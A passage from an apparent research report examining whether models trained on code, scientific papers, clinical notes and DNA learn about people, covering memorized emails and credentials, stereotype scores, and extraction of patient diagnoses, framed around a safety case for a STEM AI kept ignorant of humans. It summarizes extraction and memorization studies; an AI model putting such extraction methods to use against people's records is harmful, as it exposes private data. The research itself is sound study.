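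Codex may have learned these connections between people from code, which would make them important evidence of leakage. It may instead have got them from GPT-3, the model it started from, since people who work on the same software may also appear together on company websites and in news articles. OpenAI has published neither model's training data, so outsiders can't tell which text supplied a connection.

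Niu and colleagues also tried their method on PolyCoder, according to *codexleak usenix rebuttal*, their list of changes to the paper. Leaks from PolyCoder would be much better evidence, because its training started from random weights. Its developers shared links to the repositories they used and a digital fingerprint of each file, so researchers can download the code again and check which files are unchanged.

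### Showing that a passage came from the code

A personal detail that a code model built on a general language model outputs is still evidence of leakage if it appears in the code corpus and nowhere in the general corpus. To show this, researchers need to find a convincing match in the code corpus and search the general corpus thoroughly.

A match is convincing only if the personal detail is in the model's output but not in the prompt, and is hard to guess. An irregular username with several digits is much better evidence than an address the model could build from a name in the prompt. Some of the surrounding text should match too, because a short string could appear in a file by coincidence.

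The search has to cover every general corpus in the model's history. Researchers should search for the name, username and address separately as well as for the whole passage, because the same address might also be on someone's homepage. They should allow for differences in spacing and for disguised addresses, such as those with "at" in place of "@". They also have to search any code in the general corpora. Al-Kaswan and colleagues point out that a popular Python file could have been in all three of CodeGen's training sets, which may be why CodeGen-NL completed some Python passages before its code training began.

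Among code models built on general language models, CodeGen-Multi is probably the best for this purpose, because its developers used open corpora for both stages of training. However, Al-Kaswan and colleagues note that the Pile was no longer publicly available by December 2023, after a takedown request over some of its books, so researchers would need an existing copy. Outsiders can't search the training data of Codex or Code Llama.

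When a code model's training data is unavailable, the model's behaviour is a poor guide to what the data contained. In *Does Your Neural Code Completion Model Use My Code?*, Wan, Wan and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to judge from a model's predictions whether it had trained on a given piece of code. The classifier was right 73% of the time for CodeGPT, but the team found it difficult to tell for CodeGen and StarCoder.

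Even a perfect match and search would show only where a detail came from. The number of such details in a code model built on a general language model is a poor estimate of how many a model trained from scratch on code would memorize, because earlier training on English may make code comments easier to memorize.

### Later training can expose old data

*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that testing the general parent is an easier way to find the source. Even if a code model recites an address that its parent never produces, the address may not have come from the code training data.

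They fine-tuned general models, mainly a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights, on text that included real email addresses. In one of their datasets, they inserted each address only once into encyclopedia articles. They saved a checkpoint after every tenth of the training and tested it with 25,000 prompts. They couldn't extract some addresses at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on them, but could at later checkpoints, after it had trained on similar text. They call this assisted memorization, and it accounted for up to a third of the memorization in their experiments.

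Overlapping names seem to be the main cause. The team identified 177 addresses that became extractable in this way, removed later training text that contained the names in those addresses, and repeated that part of the training. Only 10 of the addresses were still extractable afterward.

Suppose a general model trains on one email from a Priya Raman and never reproduces her address. If its developers then train it on thousands of code files by other people called Priya, it might start to produce her address, even though it appears nowhere in the code. The general model's failure to produce an address therefore doesn't show that its training data lacked it, and comparing the two models can't replace a search of the general corpus. Borkar and colleagues likewise argue that privacy audits should cover a model's whole training history. But they didn't test code models, and they tracked addresses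 within a single fine-tuning run, so it is unclear how often code training would expose data from a model's earlier general training.

Removing personal data from a training set can also cause a model to output other personal data. When Borkar and colleagues deleted the addresses they had extracted and fine-tuned the original model again, it produced addresses it hadn't produced before. They had to do this four times before the same prompts yielded nothing new. Developers who clean a technical corpus by deleting whatever their first model outputs should therefore test the retrained model as well.

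Later training can also hide memorized text. After Salerno and colleagues fine-tuned the largest StarCoder2 on 20,000 Java files, it completed 23.5% of the original passages, down from 54.9%. The rate fell from 76% to 12% for licence texts and from 81% to 29% for data. The fine-tuned model also completed 69% of the licence texts from the new files, so it may have switched to newer wording without losing the old. If a fine-tuned code model recites no personal data, researchers should also test the checkpoint from before fine-tuning.

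### Reciting a licence header and knowing its author

Yang and colleagues sorted 381 of CodeParrot's memorized passages by hand and found licence or copyright text in 216 of them. Thousands of files can contain the same standard licence, so a model can reproduce it without having learned anything about the people who used it. Some of the passages may have no copyright line, and others may name a company rather than a person. A model that reproduces a programmer's name may have learned only that the name follows certain words.

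A model that had learned facts about a programmer could use them in a new context, such as picking out her projects from a list, even when the question resembled nothing in the training data. An extraction study doesn't test this because it measures whether the model repeats the original wording.

There is little evidence that code models trained from scratch can link two facts about the same person. In an example from Yang and colleagues, CodeParrot reproduced a public IP address with the username and password for logging in. An attacker could use these details, but all three came from a single block of settings, so the model could produce them by repeating that block.

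Wan and colleagues give an example of StarCoder writing settings for a user, including a username, email address, birthday and password. The output looks like one person's record, but they show no matching record from the training data, and a model could easily invent one. Niu and colleagues found indirect leaks that are more suggestive because they involve relationships between people, but these came from Codex.

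A better test would use two facts that never appear in the same file. Suppose one file gives a programmer's name beside her username, and a comment in another project says that the person with that username maintains the database. Researchers could give a model her name and ask which of 20 parts of that project she maintains. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time. If the model did much better than chance across several hundred programmers, it would have combined facts from separate files. SantaCoder would be a good model to test because its developers left names and usernames in the training data.

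The researchers would have to search the corpus for each pair of facts to make sure no file contained both. They should also ask the model about some pairs that do appear together. If it failed on those as well, it might not have understood the questions.

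## Galactica, a large scientific model trained from scratch

Scientific papers connect people with their work, so a model trained on them is more likely than a code model to link a name to facts about that person. Meta trained Galactica, which it released in 2022, on tens of millions of papers and abstracts. The largest version has 120 billion weights and appears to be the largest technical model trained from scratch.

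In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) mention no parent model, and they built a new vocabulary from a random 2% of their own data. In *An Evaluation on Large Language Model Outputs*, de Wynter, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe Galactica as based on OPT, an earlier general model from Meta, but this probably reflects the training software that Galactica and OPT shared.

### A mostly scientific corpus

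| Source | Tokens | Share | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 88B | 83.0% | 48 million papers and abstracts |
| Code | 7B | 6.9% | Repositories linked to research |
| Reference material | 7B | 6.5% | Wikipedia, question-and-answer sites, textbooks |
| Knowledge bases | 2B | 2.0% | Chemical compounds, proteins, genomes |
| Filtered web pages | 1B | 1.0% | Scientific and academic sites |
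| Prompts | 0.4B | 0.3% | Chemistry tasks, exam questions, dialogues |
| Other | 0.2B | 0.2% | |

The corpus totals 106 billion tokens, including about 5 billion from Wikipedia and about 1 billion from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Galactica made roughly four and a quarter passes over its data, so it processed about 21 billion tokens of Wikipedia, more than half as many tokens as PolyCoder processed in total. Most of the chosen Stack Exchange sites are technical, but some cover health, economics, cognitive science and academic life.

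Taylor and colleagues also left out some writing about people. Semantic Scholar, a search engine for papers, supplied 18 billion tokens of full text. The team dropped its papers in psychology, sociology, economics, political science, history and several other fields, along with journals whose titles contained words such as "law" or "religion". They did this because they doubted the papers' quality, not to remove information about people. They describe no such filter for the biomedical archives, which supplied more than a quarter of the corpus.

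### Scores on CrowS-Pairs

Taylor and colleagues tested Galactica for stereotypes with CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,508 sentence pairs covering stereotypes common in the United States. Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020, *CrowS-Pairs*) asked American crowd workers to write a sentence about a disadvantaged group, then change only the words that identified the group to make it about an advantaged one. One pair describes people who live in trailer parks, then people who live in mansions, as alcoholics. In about 85% of the pairs, the sentence about the disadvantaged group expresses a stereotype, and in the rest it contradicts one.

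The score is the percentage of pairs in which a model gives the more stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 50 means no overall preference. The table compares Galactica with OPT, which has 175 billion weights, and OpenAI's general model text-davinci-002.

| Type of stereotype | Pairs | text-davinci-002 | OPT | Galactica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 516 | 64.7 | 68.6 | 59.9 |
| Gender | 262 | 62.6 | 65.7 | 51.9 |
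| Social class and occupation | 172 | 73.8 | 76.2 | 65.7 |
| Nationality | 159 | 61.6 | 62.9 | 51.6 |
| Religion | 105 | 73.3 | 68.6 | 67.6 |
| Age | 87 | 64.4 | 67.8 | 69.0 |
| Sexual orientation | 84 | 76.2 | 78.6 | 77.4 |
| Physical appearance | 63 | 74.6 | 76.2 | 58.7 |
| Disability | 60 | 76.7 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Overall | 1,508 | 67.2 | 69.5 | 60.5 |

Galactica had the lowest score in every category except age and sexual orientation, where the models differed by only a few pairs. On sexual orientation, Galactica preferred the stereotyped sentence in one more pair than text-davinci-002 and one fewer than OPT. On age, it did so in one more pair than OPT and four more than text-davinci-002.

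The result was similar on StereoSet (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020), which tests whether a model assigns higher probability to stereotyped wording than to anti-stereotyped wording. Galactica scored 56.2, text-davinci-002 60.8 and OPT 59.9. Taylor and colleagues suggest that scientific text contains fewer stereotypes than the Reddit conversations in OPT's training data.

### What a score above 50 means

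With 1,508 pairs, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so a score of 60.5 is too high to be luck. Galactica tends to assign higher probability to the stereotyped sentence, but this can happen for reasons that have little to do with stereotypes.

One is word frequency. Nangia and colleagues designed their scoring method for models that fill in masked words. It counts only the words that the two sentences share, given the words that differ, because "John" might otherwise beat "Shaniqua" just by being a more common name. They knew of no reliable way to do the same for models like Galactica, which read from left to right. For these models, researchers usually add up the log-probabilities of all the words, as *MASCRDM* (2026) sets out:

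score(x) = log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Here x₁ to x_T are the tokens of the sentence, and the total includes the words that name the group. If "old people" is a more common phrase in medical papers than "young people", a model trained on those papers may give a rude sentence about old people a higher likelihood than the same sentence about young people, even if it has learned nothing rude about old people. Taylor and colleagues say only that they compared log-likelihoods, so their scores probably have this problem.

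The sentences themselves are also unreliable. Pikuliak, Beňová and Bachratý (2023), in *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures*, cite an earlier review that found only 3% of CrowS-Pairs examples admissible. They also tested RoBERTa, a general model, on StereoSet, where it gave the stereotyped word a higher probability in 71% of the sentences about gender. When they swapped the sexes, so that a sentence about lazy women became one about lazy men, RoBERTa still gave the same word a higher probability in 64% of cases. Most of its apparent bias therefore had little to do with which sex the sentence described, though the drop suggests that some of it did.

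A score of 50 would be as ambiguous here as on StereoSet, partly because opposite preferences can cancel out.

Galactica has probably learned some stereotypes, but its lower scores are weak evidence that models learn fewer of them from scientific text. BERT, a far smaller general model trained on Wikipedia and books, also scored 60.5 when Nangia and colleagues tested it with their own scoring method. StarCoder, trained on GitHub material, scored about 62.

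### What Galactica knows about society

According to Taylor and colleagues, Galactica "absorbs broad societal knowledge through sources such as Wikipedia". Their example is that the largest version can name Kota Kinabalu as the capital of the Malaysian state of Sabah. They advise against using the model for this kind of question but report its scores on the MMLU subjects outside science. Guessing would score 25% on these, and the table compares some of Galactica's scores with those of Chinchilla, a general model from DeepMind with 70 billion weights.

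| MMLU subject | Galactica, 120B | Chinchilla, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 76.5% | 89.7% |
| US foreign policy | 75.0% | 92.0% |
| High-school psychology | 74.3% | 86.6% |
| Sociology | 72.6% | 91.0% |
| International law | 71.1% | 90.9% |
| Public relations | 53.6% | 73.6% |
| Moral scenarios | 24.2% | 36.5% |

Galactica did worse than Chinchilla in every one of these subjects, but it clearly learned many facts about society. Copied test questions probably don't explain this. When the team removed questions that shared a run of 13 words with the training data, the sociology score rose slightly, to 73.0%. (OPT's scores are a poor comparison, because it got 0% on jurisprudence and 7% on European history. Results so far below chance suggest a fault in how someone ran the test.)

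Moral scenarios is the subject closest to predicting human approval, so it matters most for the safety case. Galactica did no better than guessing on the subject's 895 questions. This is mildly reassuring, though the questions have an awkward format and Chinchilla did only somewhat better.

Taylor and colleagues also ran 57 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests. In one, the model must judge whether an indirect reply means yes or no, as when someone answers an invitation with "I have to work". Galactica got 69.9% right, against 49.6% for OPT and 53.7% for BLOOM, another large general model. In another, the model must judge whether one statement about a person's beliefs follows from another. Galactica scored 53.0%, close to chance, while BLOOM scored 61.2%. Galactica therefore showed some ability to work out what people mean, but little sign that it could reason about their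 beliefs.

The training prompts make all these scores harder to interpret. Taylor and colleagues mixed about 1.3 million of them into the corpus. Most concerned chemistry, but they also included 257,000 multiple-choice questions, some about everyday common sense, and 18,000 conversations about Wikipedia topics. The team acknowledges that it did not separate the effects of the prompts from those of the scientific corpus. The prompts may have mainly taught Galactica how to take tests, allowing it to show knowledge it had gained elsewhere, or they may have supplied some of the knowledge.

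### The breadth of the corpus as a second confound

Galactica was trained from random weights, so it avoids the main problem with Minerva, which inherited knowledge from an earlier model. But its training data also included an encyclopedia, so any knowledge it has of people didn't necessarily come from scientific papers.

Galactica would probably know the capital of Sabah from Wikipedia even if papers alone could never teach it, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1, much as it is for a model that started from a general checkpoint.

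The same doubt applies to Galactica's stereotypes. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) cites earlier work in which models trained on news and Wikipedia showed considerable bias about countries, occupations and genders. The doubt applies even more to the psychology and sociology scores, since the team had dropped papers in those fields from one of its main sources. That knowledge more likely came from Wikipedia and the textbooks than from physics papers.

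Galactica is useful evidence about what happens when developers collect "scientific" text in the ordinary way. They tend to include an encyclopedia because it helps the model, and the model then learns a lot about society. The developers of a STEM AI could be much stricter, since removing Wikipedia, Stack Exchange, the web pages and the prompts would cut Galactica's corpus by only about 7%.

Researchers could compare small versions of Galactica trained with and without those sources. As with Minerva, asking the existing model about things that only the papers mention would take less compute, and Galactica's citation tests come fairly close to this.

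### Predicting citations

Taylor and colleagues replaced each citation in their corpus with the cited paper's title and an author's surname, enclosed between two markers. A citation of the original paper on long short-term memory, for example, reads "Long Short-Term Memory, Hochreiter". Galactica learned by predicting every next token, so it had to predict both the title and the surname from the text before them.

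The team tested this ability in three ways. They asked the model for the paper that introduced a given machine learning method or dataset (644 cases) and for the paper that introduced a concept from another field (110 cases). They also gave it the text leading up to each of 1,869 citations in arXiv papers held out of training, and checked whether it named the cited paper.

| Weights | Machine-learning concepts | Other concepts | Citations in unseen papers |
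|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 7.0% | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| 1.3 billion | 18.5% | 45.5% | 15.9% |
| 6.7 billion | 32.0% | 60.0% | 23.0% |
| 30 billion | 44.7% | 66.4% | 31.5% |
| 120 billion | 51.9% | 69.1% | 36.6% |

Even the version with 6.7 billion weights beat every search system the team tried. The best of those systems found 30.9% of the machine-learning papers, 17.3% of the others and 8.2% of the citations in unseen papers.

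How often the training data cited a paper mattered as much as the model's size. In a separate experiment, a model with 6.7 billion weights gave the right paper for 14% of machine-learning methods when the data cited that paper only once, and for 79% when the data cited it at least 500 times. For datasets, the rate rose from 1% to 82%. The model's wrong answers for papers cited only once were usually made-up titles. Galactica therefore probably contains far more information about famous researchers than obscure ones.

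### How much this shows about named people

Galactica's citations are probably the clearest case so far of a model trained from scratch learning about named people from papers. The best evidence is the test on unseen papers, because their sentences were new to Galactica and it couldn't succeed just by continuing a memorized passage, as CodeParrot may have done with email addresses. Wikipedia is also a less plausible source here, because it cites only a small part of the scientific literature.

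But Galactica learned very little about these people. The examples give only a surname, and "He" could belong to any of thousands of researchers. Because the surname follows the title, the model may have learned it only as the last word of a long phrase. Taylor and colleagues don't report how often the model got the surname right on its own. To test whether the model learned more than the phrase, researchers could describe a paper's result without its title, ask who wrote it, and then ask another question about the same person, such as which other result they are known for.

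The citation test measures how well Galactica predicts authors' choices of which papers to cite, as well as its knowledge of names. Galactica predicted the cited paper correctly more than a third of the time. Smaller versions favoured popular papers too heavily, while larger ones came closer to the mix of famous and obscure work that authors cite. This is a modest example of predicting what people do from technical text, and of the implicit human models that Kumar and Garrabrant describe. Most of this prediction requires no understanding of psychology, however, because the topic of a sentence usually narrows the choice to a few papers.

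De Wynter and colleagues later had nine models, including the version of Galactica with 30 billion weights, produce 75 texts each from prompts that included openings for blog posts and scientific papers. They found personal information in 31.1% of Galactica's texts, the highest rate of the nine and about twice the average.

This figure includes more than leaked facts. de Wynter and colleagues counted websites, email addresses, and the names of living people to whom a text wrongly attributed work or claims, so a model could raise its score by making such errors. Galactica also had the highest rate of factual errors, with at least one in 73.3% of its texts, and its errors were considerably more common in blog posts than in scientific papers. The high rate of personal information suggests that Galactica readily produces researchers' names, but not that it can describe their work accurately.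 The team also looked for memorized text with online plagiarism checkers instead of searching Galactica's training data, so the results can't show whether a name came from a paper or from Wikipedia.

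## Biomedical and scholarly text models trained from scratch

Galactica's training data included an encyclopedia, so we can't tell from its scores what a model learns about people from scientific papers alone. Several smaller models don't have this problem because their developers trained them from random weights on only papers or abstracts. Most use the design of BERT, a general model trained on Wikipedia and books to fill in masked words. Many other biomedical models have very similar names but started from BERT's weights.

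### Similar names, different starting points

For *SciBERT*, Beltagy, Lo and Cohan (2019) trained four versions of their model on the full text of 1.14 million papers, 82% of them biomedical and 18% in computer science. Two versions kept BERT's vocabulary and started from BERT's weights. The other two used a new vocabulary built from the papers and started from random weights. As with DeepSeek-Coder, the name alone therefore doesn't show whether a version was trained from scratch.

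In *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, Gu, Tinn and colleagues (2020) trained PubMedBERT from random weights on 14 million abstracts from PubMed, a public index of biomedical papers. They also built the model's vocabulary from PubMed. They compared PubMedBERT with earlier models on BLURB, a collection of 13 biomedical datasets they assembled.

| Model | Starting point | Training text after that | BLURB score |
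|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Random weights | Wikipedia and books, 3.3B words | 76.1 |
| SciBERT, new vocabulary | Random weights | Scientific papers, 3.2B words | 78.9 |
| PubMedBERT | Random weights | PubMed abstracts, 3.1B words | 81.2 |
| BioBERT | BERT | PubMed abstracts, 4.5B words | 80.3 |
| BlueBERT | BERT | PubMed abstracts and clinical notes, 4.5B words | 76.3 |
| ClinicalBERT | BioBERT | Clinical notes, 0.5B words | 77.3 |

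ClinicalBERT, like CodeGen-Mono, is two steps removed from its general ancestor.

Developers still disagree about whether to train from scratch or continue from a general model. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) calls this a central debate in biomedical language processing and describes a French example. DrBERT's developers trained it from scratch on 7 GB of medical text, while CamemBERT-bio's developers continued from a general French model and got competitive results with a smaller corpus at a fraction of the cost. Such savings help explain why developers still often start from general models. For example, *BioClinical ModernBERT* (2025) describes a medical model that continues from ModernBERT, a newer general model.

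### Why PubMedBERT's developers chose random weights

Gu and colleagues argue that starting from a general language model helps most when specialised text is scarce and resembles the general text. Neither condition holds in biomedicine, since PubMed has over 30 million abstracts and they are very unlike news or web pages.

A model that starts from BERT's weights usually keeps BERT's vocabulary, which lacks many medical terms. BERT splits "naloxone", a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, into four pieces and "acetyltransferase" into seven. The model must then use some of its capacity to reassemble fragments that have no medical meaning. PubMedBERT's vocabulary contains both words whole.

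The team also doubted that further training can fully undo a poor starting point. Hernandez and colleagues saw a similar problem, ossification, in small models.

To separate the effect of the vocabulary from that of the general text, they compared four training runs.

| General text first? | PubMed training | Vocabulary | BLURB score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Standard | BERT's | 80.34 |
| Yes | Standard | PubMed | 80.03 |
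| No | Half the time | PubMed | 80.23 |
| No | Full time | PubMed | 81.16 |

The last model did best, and even with half the training time, a model started from random weights roughly matched one started from a general model. But nearly two-thirds of the last model's lead over the second comes from a single test of 140 yes-or-no questions, on which they differ by about 12. The safer conclusion is that the general text didn't help, rather than that it did harm.

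Results from the SciBERT versions suggest the same conclusion. Beltagy and colleagues report that the new vocabulary raised scores by an average of 0.60 points. The versions they compared also had different starting weights, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

This is encouraging for training technical models without general text, because biomedical models seem to lose little or no skill that way. However, these models have only about 100 million weights, and in Hernandez and colleagues' experiments with code, larger models gained more from pretraining on general text.

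BLURB measures biomedical skill with tasks such as finding disease names in a sentence, deciding whether two drugs interact, and judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The similar scores of BioBERT and PubMedBERT are therefore weak evidence about what either model knows about people, just as coding scores are for code models.

### Medicine as writing about people

Medical text is about people, whereas information about people in code is mostly incidental. In one BLURB task, a model marks the words in a trial report that describe the participants, the interventions and the outcomes. A model trained on thousands of such reports could learn who takes part in studies, who drops out, and which treatments people find hard to stick to.

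Some of this literature deals with belief and behaviour. A psychiatric case report may describe a man who is certain that his neighbours are poisoning him, what he did about it, and how his doctor persuaded him to accept treatment. Developmental psychologists use stories like the one about the moved keys to study how children come to understand other people's beliefs, and PubMed indexes many of their papers. PubMedBERT may therefore have trained on descriptions of the same test that researchers would want to give it, along with the correct answer.

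A developer could drop psychiatry and psychology, as Galactica's team did with psychology papers from one of its sources. That would remove the most explicit material about people, but a cardiology abstract can still explain that patients stop taking a drug once they feel well, and an article on infection control may discuss why nurses skip handwashing when a ward is busy. Removing every such remark would remove much of clinical medicine.

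Hubinger names curing major illnesses as one of the main benefits that a STEM AI might bring, so a developer with that goal has a strong reason to include medical papers. These papers are probably the worst technical source for keeping a system ignorant of people. If a biomedical model trained from scratch passed a test about beliefs, that would be strong evidence against including medical text, but much weaker evidence that physics or mathematics papers leak the same ability.

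### Predicting the results of experiments

A small model trained only on neuroscience papers can predict experimental results about as well as neuroscientists. In *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, Luo, Sun and Love (2024) trained a model with GPT-2's architecture and 124 million weights on 1.3 billion tokens of papers from 2002 to 2022. They tested it on BrainBench, which pairs each of 200 abstracts published in 2023 with a copy in which neuroscientists have changed the result, for instance from a decrease to an increase. The version with the lower perplexity counts as the model's choice.

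Trained from random weights with a vocabulary built from the papers, the model chose correctly 63% of the time. The pretrained GPT-2, fine-tuned on the same papers, scored 63.5%, and human experts scored 63.4%. The standard error for 200 abstracts is about 3.4 points, so these scores are indistinguishable but clearly better than guessing. The test abstracts appeared after the training period, so the model is unlikely to have memorized them.

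One of BrainBench's five sections covers behavioural and cognitive neuroscience, where the result may be what people did in an experiment. A good score on that section would show that a model had learned to predict some human behaviour from papers alone. The overall score can't show this, because the other sections cover subjects such as cells and brain circuits, and many behavioural studies use animals. Researchers would also need more test items, because if the sections were equal in size, each would have 40 abstracts and its score would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

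Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, found that the models don't need text in a readable order. They trained models of three sizes on the same papers, once normally and once with every character in reverse order. The backward models did at least as well on BrainBench, and the largest models, with 774 million weights, beat the experts in both directions. But the abstracts that were hard for the models were mostly different from those that were hard for people. Difficulty for people had a correlation of 0.13 with difficulty for the forward models and 0.05 with difficulty for the backward ones, while the models correlated with each other at 0.69.

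The models seem to have learned regularities in what neuroscientists report without reasoning as an expert would. A system could conceivably learn to predict people in the same way. That would still count as leakage, but predicting the average participant in a published experiment is much less than predicting what a particular auditor will notice.

### Stereotypes in SciBERT

Robinson (2021), in *Assessing gender bias in medical and scientific masked language models with StereoSet*, tested a version of SciBERT trained from random weights and three clinical models descended from BioBERT. The StarCoder and Galactica teams also used StereoSet.

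| Model | Starting point | Gender | Profession | Race | Religion | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Random weights | 63.1 | 60.0 | 53.3 | 58.2 | 57.3 |
| RoBERTa | Random weights | 73.3 | 63.2 | 58.2 | 58.2 | 62.0 |
| SciBERT, new vocabulary | Random weights | 58.0 | 57.7 | 54.7 | 54.4 | 56.2 |
| BioClinicalBERT | BioBERT | 54.5 | 57.9 | 54.0 | 51.9 | 55.5 |
| BioDischargeSummaryBERT | BioBERT | 54.1 | 57.5 | 53.3 | 46.8 | 54.8 |
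| CORe-clinical-outcome-BioBERT | BioBERT | 50.5 overall; see below | | | | 50.5 |

CORe-clinical-outcome-BioBERT scored 54.5 on gender, 54.3 on profession, 46.5 on race and 46.8 on religion.

Robinson treats 100 as unbiased and 0 as highly biased, and concludes that the medical models are more biased than the general ones. He probably read the scale the wrong way. Each gender score matches a whole number of items out of 255, and each religion score a whole number out of 79, as expected if these are StereoSet's ordinary stereotype scores, on which Nadeem and colleagues treat 50 as neutral. RoBERTa's 73.3 for gender is also close to the 71% that Pikuliak and colleagues found when they counted stereotyped choices directly.

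On that reading, RoBERTa leans towards stereotypes the most and the clinical models the least. SciBERT's overall score is about 6 points above neutral. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap, because the overall scores are consistent with a test of roughly 2,100 items, which has a standard error of about 1.1 points.

BERT and SciBERT share an architecture, started from random weights and trained on similar amounts of text, but BERT trained on Wikipedia and books while SciBERT trained on scientific papers. Their overall scores differ by only a point, so scientific papers seem to have produced about as much stereotyped preference as the general text did, at least on this test. Because SciBERT's corpus contained no encyclopedia, this result is cleaner evidence of leakage than Galactica's scores.

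It is still modest evidence, because SciBERT's score, like RoBERTa's, may partly reflect a preference for certain words regardless of whom they describe. The clinical models' lower scores are also hard to interpret. Training on hospital notes may have weakened the stereotypes they inherited, or made them worse at ordinary sentences, which would push their scores towards 50.

Researchers could learn more by running StereoSet on the SciBERT versions that started from BERT. Those versions trained on the same papers, so a higher score would suggest that they had inherited stereotypes from general text, though their different vocabulary might also contribute.

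*Hurtful Words* (2020) reports associations with gender, ethnicity, language and type of insurance in a BERT model trained further on medical notes. After this training, the model was more confident about whether a masked pronoun should be male or female. The team suspects that it had learned links between gender and illness that go beyond biology. The added confidence probably came from the notes, because the comparison is with the same model before that training. Some of it may be sound medical knowledge, however, since a note about prostate cancer indicates the patient's sex.

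### Patients in clinical models

Hospital notes link named patients to private facts, so a model trained on them could reveal a patient's diagnosis. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, tested this with notes from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records that contains no real patient names. They added invented patient names to the notes and trained seven models on them, six starting from BERT and one from PubMedBERT.

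The models' earlier training on general text matters less than usual here. The team invented the names, so any link a model made between a name and an illness had to come from the notes.

In the simplest test, the team gave a model a sentence such as "Mr. John Doe is a patient with" and ranked possible conditions by how well they fitted. They scored the ranking by AUC, the probability that a condition the patient has ranks above one the patient doesn't have. Guessing gives 0.5. The standard model scored 0.61, but ranking conditions by how common they are, without using the name, scored 0.93. In another test, the team trained a classifier to tell from the model's internal representation of a name whether that name had appeared in the notes. It scored 0.51, against 0.50 for an ordinary BERT not trained on the notes.

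A patient's surname appeared in only 0.3% of sentences in these notes. Adding the patient's name to every sentence made little difference to most results. Lehman and colleagues caution that larger models that write text from left to right might leak more, and that stronger methods might succeed where theirs failed.

Five years later, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) found much more in their study of such a model, *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*. They started from Qwen3.5-9B, a general model with 9 billion weights, and continued its pretraining for three passes over 378,035 notes from 26,948 family-medicine patients. The notes contained real identifying details. They then asked the model to write a note about a patient, giving it different amounts of information, and checked whether the note revealed any of six sensitive diagnoses.

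To test whether the model had learned diagnoses from patients' own notes, the team compared patients whose records were in the training data with patients whose records were not, matching the groups on age, sex and number of notes. If the model had predicted diagnoses only from age or sex, it should have done equally well on both groups.

The average AUC was 0.53 with facts that an acquaintance might know, such as age, occupation and number of children, and the groups didn't differ. It rose to 0.74 with the patient's name, date of birth, last appointment, doctor and clinic, which was 0.22 higher than for patients outside the training data. It reached 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. These figures count only generated notes that mention the diagnosis in question. On average, about a third of the notes qualified for each of those two diagnoses.

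The gap between matched groups is strong evidence that the model learned facts about individuals from the notes, since its general starting point can't easily explain the gap. When given the appointment details, the model produced outputs that contained at least 30 consecutive tokens from the patient's real notes 96% of the time. Those outputs drew on an average of 2.8 different notes, and some joined passages from several notes into one. This goes further than CodeParrot, which recited login details as a single block of text. But the notes all belonged to one patient's record and probably repeated the same identifying details, which would make them much easier to connect than scattered facts about a programmer.

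Counting copied text can also overstate how much a model reveals. Ronaghi and colleagues found that 36% of the copied tokens were standard wording, similar to licence headers in code, such as a list of symptoms that the patient didn't have.

A STEM AI developer would have no reason to include identifiable hospital records, and published medical text may leave weaker traces in a model than those records would. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) compares Meditron, a medical model built on Llama 2, with Llama 2 itself. Meditron reproduced 30-token passages from clinical guidelines at a rate of 10.5%, compared with 1.2% for Llama 2. The difference was smaller for biomedical papers. The gap also depends on which general model is used for comparison, since the newer Llama 3 reached 5.8% on the guidelines without Meditron's medical training.

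### Models trained on DNA

Some biological models train on sequences instead of sentences. A protein model reads strings of letters that stand for amino acids, and a DNA model may need only four letters. These sequences contain no descriptions of a hospital's night shift, references to a nurse as "she" or reports of what a patient believes. Training on sequences alone therefore removes almost everything relevant to the safety case, but human DNA still contains information about people.

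A model trained on genomes can pick up ancestry. *HELICS* (2026) describes a model that generates artificial human genomes, trained on data from UK Biobank, a large British health study. When the team mapped the model's internal representations of people it hadn't trained on, those with the same self-reported ancestry tended to fall close together. The map is only a qualitative illustration, and the generated genomes were less accurate for under-represented groups. A model can also learn which genetic variants tend to occur together without learning what anyone thinks about the people who carry them.

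Many DNA models probably learn less than this about human groups. *MutBERT* (Long, Su and colleagues, 2025) points out that people's genomes are nearly identical, so a model trained on whole genomes may struggle to learn the rare differences. *Genos*, a paper on a model of human DNA, observes that the training data for Evo 2, a well-known DNA model, favours coverage of many species over human diversity. *Ancestry-specific performance of variant effect predictors in clinical variant classification* reports that few studies have examined how ancestry affects the clinical tools that predict whether a genetic variant is harmful.

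DNA models can also memorize particular sequences. In *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models*, Nemecek, Li and colleagues (2026) planted 100 random sequences, each 64 letters long, among 1,000 others and fine-tuned four models on the mixture. They gave each model the start of a planted sequence and checked whether it recovered the rest. Evo, with 7 billion weights, recovered every planted sequence when the surrounding data was real DNA, even those that appeared only once. DNABERT-2, with 117 million weights, recovered between 9% and 17%.

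This test was close to a worst case, because some sequences appeared up to 20 times and the planted copies made up nearly half of the training set. The real DNA came from bacteria, yeast and a benchmark covering several species, not from individual patients. The privacy risk is still serious, since Nemecek and colleagues note that a few hundred variants can identify a person and that relatives share many of them. But someone would need a separate database to attach a name to a recovered sequence.

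Sequences are much safer training data than medical papers for a developer who wants a system to know nothing about how people think. But a model trained only on sequences can't read a paper, follow an instruction in English or explain its answer.
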